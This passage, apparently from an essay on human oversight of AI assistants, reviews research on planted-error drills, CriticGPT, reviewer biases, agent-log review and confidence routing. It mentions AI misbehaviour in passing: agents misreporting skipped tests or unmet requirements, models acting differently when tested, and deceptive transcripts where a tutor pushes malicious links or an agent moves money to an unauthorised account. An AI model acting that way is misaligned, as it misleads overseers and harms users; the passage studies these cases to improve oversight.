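The main example is a doctor who uses AI to draft emails to patients. Perhaps one draft in a thousand would contain a planted error, and the system would block the doctor from sending it. A doctor who sends 50 of these emails a week would get a planted error about every 20 weeks, and would need nearly eight years to get 20 of them. A hospital could get a result sooner by pooling its doctors' results, but it would then know only the group's catch rate, not any one doctor's. Planting errors more often would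 also give faster results, but it might make the doctors unusually alert.

Drills can also do harm. Hunter and colleagues warn that staff may become anxious, start rejecting good advice, or switch to AI tools that their employer can't monitor. They would never run a live drill in nuclear command, where a single false message could be catastrophic. They also had not shown that drills work. They had outlined a trial with at least 150 medical students but had not run it. One group would answer questions alone, another with AI help, and a third with AI help and one or two drills.

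The group working alone is also needed to show whether reliance on the assistant caused a mistake, because a student who accepts a planted misdiagnosis may not have known the right answer anyway.

### Planted bugs in OpenAI's CriticGPT study

An early study of AI-assisted oversight used planted errors to test both people and an AI assistant. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to find mistakes in code that ChatGPT had written. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into the code and describe each one. The contractors also had to check that an AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, although the researchers did not strictly enforce this.

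Other contractors then reviewed the code. They had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each example. Both CriticGPT and an ordinary version of ChatGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the contractors did. McAleese and colleagues thought this was mainly because the contractors wrote shorter reviews and, to a lesser extent, because they had gaps in their specialist knowledge.

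CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist. Longer reviews caught more real problems but contained more false ones, and CriticGPT reported nonexistent bugs and made trivial complaints much more often than people did. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's review produced much more complete reviews than contractors working alone. The edited reviews were no more complete than CriticGPT's own, but they contained fewer nonexistent bugs and trivial complaints because contractors often deleted its comments. They still contained more nonexistent bugs than reviews by people working alone.

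On bugs that ChatGPT had produced naturally, raters preferred CriticGPT's review to a person's in 63% of comparisons and the team's review to a person's in 60%. The gap between those two figures could be due to chance. In a separate experiment, contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a hard programming problem was correct, without running the code. An early critic's comments did not significantly help them. Current models are far more capable than CriticGPT, but a reviewer still faces a trade-off between missed errors and invented ones.

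The researchers also ran the critic on training answers that a first contractor had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, contractors agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without the critic's help, they gave a similarly low rating only 6% of the time. The gap somewhat overstates the critic's effect, because only the 24% figure is limited to answers in which the critic had reported a problem.

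### Estimating the errors nobody found

An overseer can also use planted errors to estimate how many natural ones a reviewer missed. Suppose the overseer hides 20 errors in an assistant's summaries, and the reviewer finds 12 of them along with 9 natural errors. The reviewer's catch rate on planted errors is 12/20, or 60%. If the rate is the same for natural errors, the 9 are 60% of the total, so there were 9/0.6 = 15 natural errors and the reviewer missed 6.

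The estimate is rough even if that condition holds. Finding 12 of 20 is compatible with a true catch rate between about 39% and 78%, which would put the number of natural errors anywhere from 12 to 23. If the condition fails, the estimate can be much further out:

| Reviewer's real catch rate on natural errors | Natural errors in total | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 1 |
| 60% (the same as for planted errors) | 15 | 6 |
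| 45% | 20 | 11 |
| 30% | 30 | 21 |

In the CriticGPT study, the planted bugs were more severe on average than the natural bugs in the comparison set, and harder for people to find. If planted bugs were generally harder to find, the calculation would overstate the number of missed errors. But the comparison set contained only natural bugs that a contractor had already caught. The bugs that nobody had caught may have been harder to find than any the contractors planted.

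Planted errors can also differ in kind from real ones. McAleese and colleagues found that one version of CriticGPT, trained mostly on planted bugs, had learned not to report many types of error that were rare among those bugs. A reviewer who practises on the same planted errors for months could develop the same habit.

Testers also cannot rely on their own sense of how hard a case is for a tool. Before The Paper ran its test, its fact-checkers ranked the ten photographs by difficulty. They thought a street scene beside the Hall of Justice in Los Angeles was the easiest, because it showed a clear bus stop sign and a landmark. It came seventh in the tools' combined scores, largely because Gemini placed it in Japan. The tools did best on a photograph that the fact-checkers had ranked fifth, with every answer within 1 km.

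Planted errors resemble real ones more closely if the overseer takes them from mistakes the assistant made in earlier work, though these are still only mistakes that somebody managed to find. Two reviewers can also test their thoroughness without planted errors by searching the same material separately and comparing their findings. If the first finds 9 errors, the second finds 10, and 6 are the same, then the second reviewer caught two thirds of the first one's errors. Assuming the second reviewer also caught two thirds of all the errors, the estimated total is 15. This works only if the reviewers are independent. If both tend to overlook the same errors, their findings will overlap more and the estimate will be too low.

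### When a test stops matching the work

An error rate from one kind of material may not apply to another. *From Pixels to Places* (2025) tested ten models and found that they located pictures from North America and Western Europe more accurately than pictures from less well represented regions. Success depended mainly on urban, outdoor and street-level scenes and on recognisable landmarks. The photographs that Di Gisi and colleagues used came mostly from Europe, and GeoRC's scenes came from places that Google Street View covers. An investigator could learn little from these results about how well a tool can locate grainy footage from a village in Sudan. AI-image detectors have a similar weakness with war photographs.

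Overseers can make the same mistake by testing an assistant on short transcripts and then using it on runs that last for days. The code in the CriticGPT study was typically short, and McAleese and colleagues said it did not represent the work of future agents. The best test cases are a random sample of the overseer's own recent work, with answers from a slower, more careful check.

The tool must also behave in use as it did in the test. Companies often change their products after others have tested them. After releasing GPT-5, OpenAI removed the option to choose o4-mini-high, so Bellingcat's June result applied to a tool its readers could no longer use. Chatbots' answers also vary from run to run, and The Paper ran its test only once. An overseer can deal with both problems by running each case several times and repeating the test after every update. Some AI models may also behave differently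 when they detect a test, and repeating the test wouldn't solve that.

### A rough rate or an impression

Few tests meet all of these demanding conditions. But a user who doesn't test the tool will rely on an impression to decide how far to trust it.

Goedecke's *The famous o3 "GeoGuessr" prompt did not work* shows how wrong an impression can be. In April 2025 the journalist Kelsey Piper noticed that OpenAI's o3 model was surprisingly good at geolocation. She had built up a long set of instructions for it by asking, whenever it got a picture wrong, how it could have avoided the mistake, and then adding the answer. Other people tried her instructions, saw good results and credited the instructions.

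Goedecke compared the famous instructions with a simple request on 200 photographs from public websites. The median error for o3 was 83 km with the simple request and 102 km with the famous instructions. The model placed 58 photographs within 25 km with the simple request and 59 with the famous instructions. People had been impressed by a model that was already good at the task. The test took about six hours of distracted work and cost about $15.

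Some readers objected that o3 might have been trained on the public photographs. That could have made its errors smaller than they would be on new pictures, but it would have helped o3 with either set of instructions, so the comparison between them is still fair. The objection is stronger against another of Goedecke's results, that the newer GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 had median errors of 163 km and 157 km, because different models may have memorized different pictures.

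Goedecke thinks benchmarks can mislead but are still better than impressions. That is usually right for choosing between two tools or two sets of instructions, since many flaws in a test affect both equally. It is less true when someone needs to show that a tool's absolute error rate is low. To claim that an assistant misses sabotage in fewer than one in a thousand transcripts that contain it, an overseer would need the assistant to check about 3,000 such transcripts without a miss. Almost all of that sabotage would have to be planted, so the claim would also depend on how closely it resembled real sabotage.

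## Why people accept an assistant's mistakes

Reviewers miss planted errors for different reasons. Some never look at the relevant line, while others look at it, doubt the assistant and then accept its answer anyway. The missed error alone doesn't show which of these happened. Research on automated advice distinguishes such mistakes from the habits of thought behind them.

### Two biases and two kinds of mistake

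Automation bias is the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct and to pay too little attention to evidence against it. Confirmation bias is the broader tendency to favour information that fits an existing belief, whether the belief came from a machine, a colleague or a hunch. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) emphasise that over-reliance and under-reliance are behaviour, not attitudes. A reviewer who distrusts an assistant can still over-rely on it, for example because there is no time to check.

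Suppose an agent had to run all of a program's tests but skipped two. An overseer skims the log and suspects this, but then reads in the assistant's summary that every test ran. Dropping the suspicion for that reason is over-reliance. The likely cause is automation bias if the overseer assumed that software which had processed the whole log must be right. It is confirmation bias if the overseer went back to the log expecting to find that the tests had run, accepted the agent's message "all tests passed" as proof, and skimmed past the line that listed two skipped tests.

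When the overseer and the assistant disagree at first, there are four possible outcomes:

| Overseer's first answer | Assistant's answer | Overseer's final answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two skipped | All ran | All ran | Over-reliance |
| Two skipped | All ran | Two skipped | Overseer rightly rejects the advice |
| All ran | Two skipped | All ran | Under-reliance |
| All ran | Two skipped | Two skipped | Overseer rightly accepts the advice |

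Confirmation bias can also cause under-reliance. An overseer who is sure that all the tests ran may search the log only for signs that they did, and so reject an assistant's correct report that some didn't.

If the overseer and the assistant both start with the wrong answer "all ran", and the final answer is the same, nobody can tell whether the overseer relied on the assistant, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out. Researchers therefore need to know a person's first answer to measure over-reliance. People also make errors of omission, which *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes as missing problems that an automated aid did not flag. An overseer who opens only the transcripts the assistant flagged as suspicious never forms a first answer about the others.

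### When deferring makes sense

Suppose an assistant answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 900 right. Someone who always agrees with it also gets 900 right, which may be far better than they could do alone, so agreeing with any single answer is sensible. But always agreeing is useless as oversight, because the person catches none of the 100 errors. Anyone who treated that person's verdicts as ground truth would calculate an error rate of zero for the assistant.

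A reviewer who has some reason to doubt an answer may still do better to accept it. Suppose an assistant gets 900 of 1,000 answers right, and the reviewer notices a warning sign, such as a vague citation, in half of the wrong answers and a tenth of the right ones. That is 50 wrong answers and 90 right ones, so an answer with the sign is still right 64% of the time. A reviewer who overturned all 140 would end with 860 right answers, 40 fewer than by accepting everything. If *a* is the assistant's accuracy, overturning answers with the sign improves the result only when the sign is more than *a*/(1 − *a*) times as common in wrong answers as in right ones. That threshold is 9 times for an assistant that is right 90% of the time, and 99 times for one that is right 99% of the time.

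The reviewer can also look up the 140 answers in a better source. If the source settles all of them, the number of correct answers rises to 950, and the reviewer has caught half of the errors by checking 14% of the answers. An overseer's doubts can therefore help decide what to investigate even when they are too weak to justify overruling the assistant.

People tend to check an assistant's work less after it has done well. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of AI. One said they examined a system's work at first and then stopped: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

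### Questioning a model that was right three times in four

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested whether people who know that a model is usually right can do better than simply agreeing with it. They recruited 192 people online and gave each person four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. For each person, the model's direct answer was right on exactly three of the four.

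Participants first gave their own answer and a probability that it was correct. They then questioned the model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5, for as long as they liked, but could not consult anything else. They spent about seven minutes on each question. Before the conversation they were right 55% of the time, slightly better than guessing. Afterwards they were right 71% of the time, significantly below the model's 75%.

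That average combines the model's mistakes that people corrected with the new mistakes they introduced. Each of the 192 people saw one question that the model had got wrong, and 72 of them answered it correctly. Their overall score implies that they also gave wrong answers to about 100 of the 576 questions that the model had got right. Like the reviewer who overturned every suspicious answer, they would have scored higher by deferring.

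Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations to see how people succeeded. In 20 of them, the model gave the right answer this time. Another 12 involved luck, prior knowledge, outside help or an apparent slip in entering the answer. In the remaining 40, people drew out contradictory statements, worked out the answer by approaching the question from several directions, or both.

The instructions had suggested that participants ask about specific facts before asking for an overall answer, or present each option as a separate true-or-false question. They also suggested resetting the conversation and asking again, because the model tended to defend its earlier mistakes. The researchers later had GPT-3.5 imitate each participant's questioning on 72 other questions. The best participant's long conversations raised its score from 75% to 84.9%, apparently because they led the model to reconsider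 its first answer.

Half of the participants also saw the model's argument for each of the two answers before they began. This group was right more often on the questions the model had got wrong, but that finding came from an exploratory analysis, so it needs repeating. The group's overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but the planned tests found no significant overall benefit.

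The arguments also made people less willing to move towards the model's answer in general, and their final probabilities were less accurate. This is to be expected when the model is right three times in four, because confident agreement with it is usually justified.

The experiment used the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, so these results are weak evidence about how often people would catch a current model's errors. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would probably fail against a model whose false beliefs were consistent, or one that was good at deceiving.

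### An earlier success, reanalysed

A 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues gave a more hopeful result. People who could talk to a model answered difficult questions better than either people alone or the model alone. The researchers thought that cross-examining the model had helped.

Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations, and what they found doesn't fit this explanation well. On questions of factual knowledge, people who answered correctly had sent an average of 4.5 messages, while those who answered incorrectly had sent 5.6. In a repeat of the experiment, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. People who reset the conversation to question the model afresh were also less likely to be right.

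Part of the original success could have come from a simpler strategy, in which people answered for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's. Suppose a person is certain of the answer to 30% of the questions, and the model gets 70% right whether or not the person knows the answer. The person gets that 30% right and 70% of the remainder, or 79% in total, without detecting any errors in the model's reasoning. This advantage over the model alone disappears once the model correctly answers every question the person can.

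The reanalysis doesn't prove that long conversations did harm, because people probably sent more messages about questions they found hard. The experiment also included questions about long reading passages, where the number of messages was unrelated to accuracy. On those questions, people may have contributed something other than knowledge the model lacked.

### Research that strengthened wrong beliefs

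The participants who questioned GPT-3.5 had little time and no outside sources, so Recchia and colleagues ran a second study without those limits. They hired 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 questions over several weeks for at least $840. The freelancers gave a first opinion, read an answer and explanation by the June 2023 version of GPT-4, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time.

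Half of the freelancers also received a list of things to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. This group was right 73% of the time and the other group 74%. Specialists judged only about 40% of the suggestions likely to point a non-expert in a useful direction.

Researching GPT-4's answer raised people's confidence in it even when it was wrong. This happened even among freelancers who could earn $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suspect confirmation bias: finding support for any claim in the explanation may have made people surer of its conclusion. For example, an explanation of a legal case can state the law correctly but misapply it, and a search would then confirm most of its claims.

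This reading is plausible, but the questions were hard, and an unbiased search might also have found more support for some of the wrong answers. People became more confident in right answers than in wrong ones, so the research had some value.

Ten other people did the same research without seeing any AI answers, and they also averaged 73%. But their scores varied much more. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 freelancers who had seen GPT-4's answers, and two scored 50% and 58%. The researchers had not assigned these ten at random, and ten people are too few to support a firm conclusion. Still, we would expect this pattern if seeing the answers pulled everyone's score towards GPT-4's own 75%, which helps weak participants and holds back strong ones.

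### Reviewing an agent's work

People who oversee agents have to judge a long series of actions as well as an answer. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people do this, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent was Magentic-UI, which operates a web browser and shows its plan, its actions and screenshots of the pages it visits.

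In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. One was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six, the agent could not find the price of a child's pass and estimated it, which only three of the participants noticed. In another task, a participant read in the log that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart and believed it, although the browser showed only two.

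The second study compared three shorter ways of presenting the agent's work: a flowchart of its steps, a written summary with links to screenshots, and a "specification" that listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked summary and 65% with the specification. Each format came with different tasks, so differences in task difficulty may explain some of the gap.

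Participants often wrote that they accepted wrong answers because the agent's process looked reasonable. One explained that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". A sensible plan is weak evidence that the answer is right, because an agent can plan to look up the right price and then read the wrong line of the page.

For the third study, the researchers built the specification into the full record, with links from each requirement to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary one. Half of the answers were wrong.

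| | Ordinary display | Clearer display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence (1 to 7) when people accepted a right answer | 5.1 | 4.7 |
| Confidence when people accepted a wrong answer | 3.6 | 4.8 |

With the clearer display, people worked somewhat faster and felt surer overall, but their two extra correct judgements out of 48 could easily be chance. With the ordinary display, people were less sure when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one, so low confidence was a useful warning. More worryingly, that difference disappeared with the clearer display. The researchers had copied the agent's own account into the checklist, so if the agent wrongly recorded a requirement as met, participants saw a green tick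 beside it.

The study had only 12 participants, so it can't rule out a real gain or loss in accuracy. But in an experiment with 36 people who used a coding agent, Dissanayake and colleagues also found that confidence was a poor guide. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a mistake but still passed the automatic checks. Although the instructions explained that these checks covered only basic functions, participants missed the mistake in 43 of 71 cases. In 34 of those 43, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

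Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful. Those who caught one hidden mistake and missed another generally reported checking more thoroughly in the task where they caught it. An overseer may therefore learn more by asking what a reviewer checked than by asking how sure they are.

### Answering before seeing the assistant's view

Forensic laboratories use blind verification because people can't defer to an answer they haven't seen. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends that people who supervise agents also record their own view before they see the agent's answer.

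In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested whether the order matters by having some participants make their own judgement before seeing an AI's assessment and others afterwards. They asked 150 people in Spain to read witness statements and rate each of three defendants' likelihood of guilt as high, medium or low. The researchers had invented the AI system, and its assessments were right in the first two cases and wrong in the third.

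In the third case, 66% of the people who judged before seeing the AI's wrong assessment were right, compared with 37% of those who saw it first. After the people who judged first had seen the assessment and could revise their verdict, only 43% of them were right. In the other group, 34% were right when they confirmed or changed the AI's assessment, and the difference between 43% and 34% could be due to chance.

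Only 25 of the 150 participants adopted the wrong assessment outright, while 58 gave the right verdict and the other 67 chose "medium". An assistant's mistake can do damage just by making reviewers unsure of something they had judged correctly.

In a second experiment with 260 people and nine cases, the witness statements were less ambiguous. When the statements pointed to innocence and the AI's assessment pointed to guilt, people who judged before seeing the assessment put the probability of guilt at 18 out of 100 on average, compared with 28 for people who had already seen it.

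Answering first therefore protects the first answer much better than the final one, so an overseer who uses the method should keep both answers and investigate any disagreement.

Judging first also means working without the assistant's help at first. In the two cases where the AI was right, 63% of the people who had seen its assessment judged both correctly, compared with 35% of those who judged first. That comparison overstates the disadvantage, because the people who judged first had not yet seen the assessment and could still benefit from it. In the second experiment, the corresponding difference was not significant.

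Answering before seeing the AI's answer may also make people stubborn. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 cases in which a person's first answer differed from an AI's. For each extra point of confidence in the first answer, on a five-point scale, the odds that the person would switch fell by 42%, after allowing for whether the AI was right. One more point of confidence would therefore reduce an even chance of switching to about 37%. All the participants answered first, so the study doesn't show that answering first caused the stubbornness.

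### Other remedies and their costs

Researchers use the term "cognitive forcing functions" for steps that make people stop and think, such as answering before seeing the AI's answer or writing down why the AI might be wrong. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that the steps that reduce over-reliance most are often those people find most frustrating. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three such steps failed to reduce how much an AI's recommendations influenced judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

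The evidence that training helps is mixed. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their solutions had done after the first three coding tasks. Participants then caught 51% of the hidden mistakes in the next three tasks, up from 28%. Everyone in the second round had received this feedback, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. A visible failure seemed to help only briefly. Participants caught half of the hidden mistakes in tasks immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between.

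Skill in the underlying task seems to matter more than experience with AI. Advanced Python programmers caught 57% of the hidden mistakes and beginners caught 17%, while people who used agents often did no better than people who rarely did. But wrong suggestions can mislead experts too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI system. The most experienced group rated 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. The least experienced group's accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

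More time helps only if people spend it on something that could reveal the error. In the coding experiment, participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the hidden mistake and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time was probably spent fixing the mistake. Participants also spent a larger share of their time not typing when they caught the mistake, perhaps because they were reading the code or thinking about unusual inputs. The freelancers who researched GPT-4's answers had 20 minutes for each question and mostly became more certain of what they had read.

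Laboratory results may not carry over to daily work, and *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most controlled studies of oversight use artificial tasks. Participants in these experiments encountered errors in a quarter to two thirds of their tasks. Someone whose assistant is wrong once in 200 answers has much less reason to stay alert, and a procedure that adds five minutes to each answer would take that person more than 16 hours for each error it could catch.

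A remedy can also appear to work merely by making people distrust the assistant. In an experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people overrode an AI's advice in 30.5% of cases, made up of 20.8% where the advice was right and 9.7% where it was wrong. They would have been correct at least 11 percentage points more often if they had always accepted the advice. Varying how much detail and explanation people saw changed how often they followed the advice, but did not make them better at telling good advice from bad.

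## When a human check improves on a better assistant

Always accepting a good assistant's answers is hard to beat, but a less accurate person can still improve on it if the assistant gets some cases wrong that the person gets right, and if there is a way to find those cases without already knowing the answers. Complementarity, where the two together do better than either alone, requires both conditions.

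### Opportunity and risk

Suppose an assistant answers 880 of 1,000 questions correctly and a person answers 750 correctly. Both are right on 690 questions, only the assistant is right on 190, only the person is right on 60, and neither is right on the remaining 60. Someone who always knew which of them to believe would get 940 right. Always believing the person would gain 60 correct answers over using the assistant alone, but lose 190.

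*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) defines the opportunity as the share of cases that only the person gets right, and the risk as the share that only the AI gets right. Here the opportunity is 6% and the risk is 19%. The opportunity is the most that a human check can add to the AI's accuracy.

Nobody can choose perfectly, so developers need a rule. In confidence routing, they keep the AI's answer where its confidence is high and send the other cases to people. Suppose a share *q* of the cases goes to people, who get a fraction *h* of them right, and the AI would have got a fraction *a* of the same cases right. Total accuracy then changes by

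*q*(*h* − *a*).

The formula doesn't include the person's accuracy on the cases the AI keeps. People can be much worse than the AI overall and still help, as long as they are better on the cases they receive.

### Routing by confidence at Google DeepMind

The fact-checking experiment at Google DeepMind is the clearest success so far. Jain and colleagues trained a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro to split a sentence into separate claims, search the web, select quotations, reason about each claim and give a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded the answers that broke the required format, which left about 33, and took the majority verdict. The AI's confidence was the share of the remaining answers that agreed with the majority, so a split of 20 to 13 would mean a confidence of 61%.

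On average, five or six people rated each of the 1,918 sentences. Their majority vote was right 80.6% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individuals and 87.7% for the AI. (An appendix gives 84.7% for what appears to be the same majority vote, still below the AI.) The researchers then let people's majority vote decide the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower. On those, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and people 71.3%.

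The published percentages are enough to reconstruct the result. The last column covers people who saw evidence the AI had collected, and they were right on 84.5% of the 280 cases.

| | Sentences | Right: AI alone | Right: routing to unassisted people | Right: routing to people with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI confidence above 62% | 1,638 | 1,513 | 1,513 | 1,513 |
| AI confidence 62% or lower | 280 | 169 | 200 | 237 |
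| All | 1,918 | 1,682 | 1,713 | 1,750 |
| Accuracy | | 87.7% | 89.3% | 91.2% |

The paper gives the last figure as 91.3%, and rounding probably explains the difference. The AI was right on about 92% of the sentences it kept. Routing therefore added 31 correct labels with unassisted people and 68 with people who had evidence. The second gain raised accuracy by only three and a half points, but it removed 29% of the AI's errors.

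Routing worked because the sentences that were hard for the AI were less hard for people. The AI's accuracy fell from 92% on the sentences it kept to 60.5% on the others, while the accuracy of people's majority vote fell only from about 82% to 71%.

The researchers chose the 62% threshold after seeing which values worked best on the same sentences, so the gain is probably somewhat smaller on new ones. A lucky choice of threshold is unlikely to explain the whole gain, because a range of thresholds below 74% also beat the AI alone.

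Routing also leaves the AI's confident mistakes uncorrected. About 125 of the AI's 236 errors were among the 1,638 sentences it kept. An overseer who routes by confidence should still check a random sample of the confident answers, because those errors will otherwise go unnoticed.

### Showing evidence without a verdict

Before the round that reached 84.5%, Jain and colleagues compared ways to help people with the low-confidence sentences. They divided raters into ten groups of about 72. One group worked without help, and the others saw different parts of the AI's output: its search results, selected quotations, reasoning, verdicts or stated confidence. Another group saw two complete outputs that argued for opposite verdicts, as in a debate.

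The table shows how often individual raters were right on the 280 sentences. The 45% figure follows from the other two in its row.

| What raters saw | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

Search results with quoted evidence were the only form of help that significantly improved on raters working alone. They helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Verdicts with reasoning helped most when the AI was right but did serious harm when it was wrong, so raters gained little from them overall.

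A likely reason is that a quotation can be accurate even when the conclusion drawn from it is wrong. A program had checked that each quotation appeared word for word in the search results, but the AI's verdict on these sentences was wrong about two times in five. Raters who saw only quotations had to draw the conclusion themselves, whereas Recchia and colleagues' freelancers had read GPT-4's conclusion before they looked at any sources.

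Raters who saw search results without selected quotations did no better than raters without help, so the AI's selection seems to have been useful. The debate format neither misled nor helped people, but this was a weak trial of debate because nobody had trained the model to argue both sides and raters had twice as much text to read as in the next longest format. In a separate test with a bonus for accuracy, raters who saw reasoning and verdicts still did worse than raters without help on the sentences the AI got wrong.

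These groups were too small to give a reliable majority vote on each sentence, so the researchers repeated the evidence condition with 264 people. Individuals were right on 75.1% of the 280 sentences and the majority vote on 84.5%. Evidence added six points to individual accuracy when the researchers compared groups working at the same time, which is the fair test of its effect. Majority-vote accuracy rose more, from 71.3% to 84.5%, but many of the 264 people had taken part before, and practice probably accounts for some of that rise.

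The gain also took a lot of human time. People who had evidence rated about 15 sentences an hour. At five ratings per sentence, the 280 sentences would take about 93 hours, or nearly an hour and a half for each of the 68 extra correct labels. That may be reasonable for a test set that developers will use for years, but it is too slow for checking everything a popular chatbot writes.

### What changed when the raters had practised

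Jain and colleagues ran a third round with the same pool of raters, who by then had done more fact-checking for this project and others. Individual raters working alone were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1%.

Routing still beat the AI alone, with a total accuracy of 90.3% when people had no help. Showing them evidence no longer made a real difference (90.5%). Total accuracy was 89.3% with reasoning and verdicts, and 88.9% when the AI's confidence was added. On the 280 low-confidence sentences, adding all of this help significantly lowered individual accuracy, from 74.1% to 70.0%.

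Perhaps the AI's quotations had mainly spared inexperienced raters from poor searches, and practised raters could find good sources themselves, though the experiment can't confirm this. It does show that an overseer can't test a form of help once and assume it will keep working, because the people using it change. The 91.3% is also better read as the best result than as a typical one. Even practised raters with evidence did not reach it again, although each sentence had fewer ratings in the third round, which weakens a majority vote.

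### A harder test with more kinds of task

Fact-checking suits people with a search engine. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tried the same approach on a wider range of tasks, using GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model well behind the current ones, and online workers who had experience evaluating AI and could use the internet. The 1,886 items came from nine sources and included reading comprehension, graduate-level science, logic puzzles and factual questions. For three of the sources, people read transcripts and decided whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously.

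The researchers dropped 300 questions that the AI almost always got right, used 40% of the rest to set the routing thresholds, and tested on the remaining 952. This avoids the main weakness in the Google DeepMind result, where the same sentences were used to set the thresholds and to test them.

The AI was right on 68.9% of the test items, and the majority answer from three people was right on 49.9%. The best routing rule reached 69.3%, which is 0.4 percentage points, or about four items, better than the AI alone. Three of the four were factual questions that suited a web search, much like the task at Google DeepMind. The gain could easily be due to chance. The researchers estimated that a study of this size had only a 5.4% probability of detecting such a small effect.

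The gain was small partly because people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of items, so even perfect routing would have reached only 77.8% accuracy. The routing rule also fell far short of that maximum, with a net gain of four correct answers out of a possible 85 or so.

The AI's low confidence was a poor guide to where people could help. On the 122 test items where the AI was least confident, it was right 37.7% of the time, and the majority answer of unassisted people was right 35.2% of the time. At Google DeepMind, people had beaten the AI by 11 points on its uncertain cases. Here, many of the uncertain questions were hard for everyone, so nothing was gained by sending them to people who couldn't answer them either.

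On the deception transcripts, the AI's confidence was almost useless for telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Researchers measure this with AUROC, the chance that a model was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. A perfect signal scores 1, and a coin toss scores 0.5. The best of 39 ways of calculating confidence scored 0.523 on these transcripts.

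Adjusting the confidence figures can't fix this. An AI that is right on 77% of transcripts and reports 77% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, meaning its stated confidence matches its accuracy, but its confidence figures don't help an overseer decide which transcripts to read.

People had the most to add when checking for deception. In one set of transcripts, an AI tutor secretly tried to get users to do something unsafe, and people slightly outperformed GPT-5-mini (83.3% to 81.7%). People noticed manipulation that GPT-5-mini missed, such as a tutor steering the conversation towards a researcher's email address, while GPT-5-mini noticed technical threats that people missed, such as suspicious links. Xu and colleagues suggest routing cases to people or the AI by type of threat instead of by confidence. The idea is sensible, but they found the pattern by reading the results, so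 it would need to be tested on new transcripts.

### Splitting a task until the question disappears

Xu and colleagues also tried two forms of help on the low-confidence items. In the first, people saw the AI's two most likely answers with short explanations. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, but nearly all of the reliable gain came from items the AI had got right. On items the AI had got wrong, people adopted one of its suggestions 61% of the time, and their accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which could be due to chance.

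In the second, the AI split each item into smaller questions, answered those it was confident about, left the others to a person, and then combined all the answers into one. This helped with factual questions that needed several lookups, and with long stories, where the smaller questions directed attention to the relevant passages.

The method got all 17 deception transcripts in this part of the test wrong, whereas unassisted people had got nine right. In one transcript, a tutor chatting about gardening was secretly trying to make the user click a malicious link. The AI divided the transcript into ten questions about weeds, groundcover plants and keeping cats away, but none was about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. In another, an agent moved money to an unauthorised account. The AI produced 14 questions about spreadsheet columns and payment checks, and answered them all itself.

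Seventeen transcripts are too few to estimate a failure rate, and a better prompt would probably avoid this particular mistake. But the example shows that when an assistant decides what the reviewer will look at, every small answer can be correct and the important question can still go unanswered.

### Corrections that people stopped making

The study by Shi and colleagues is a larger successor focused on safety. Its 416 raters judged 3,957 items, including unsafe plans by agents, biased answers and deceptive transcripts. The researchers chose sets of tasks on which a screening model was right less than 70% of the time, so the AI's errors were more common than in ordinary use.

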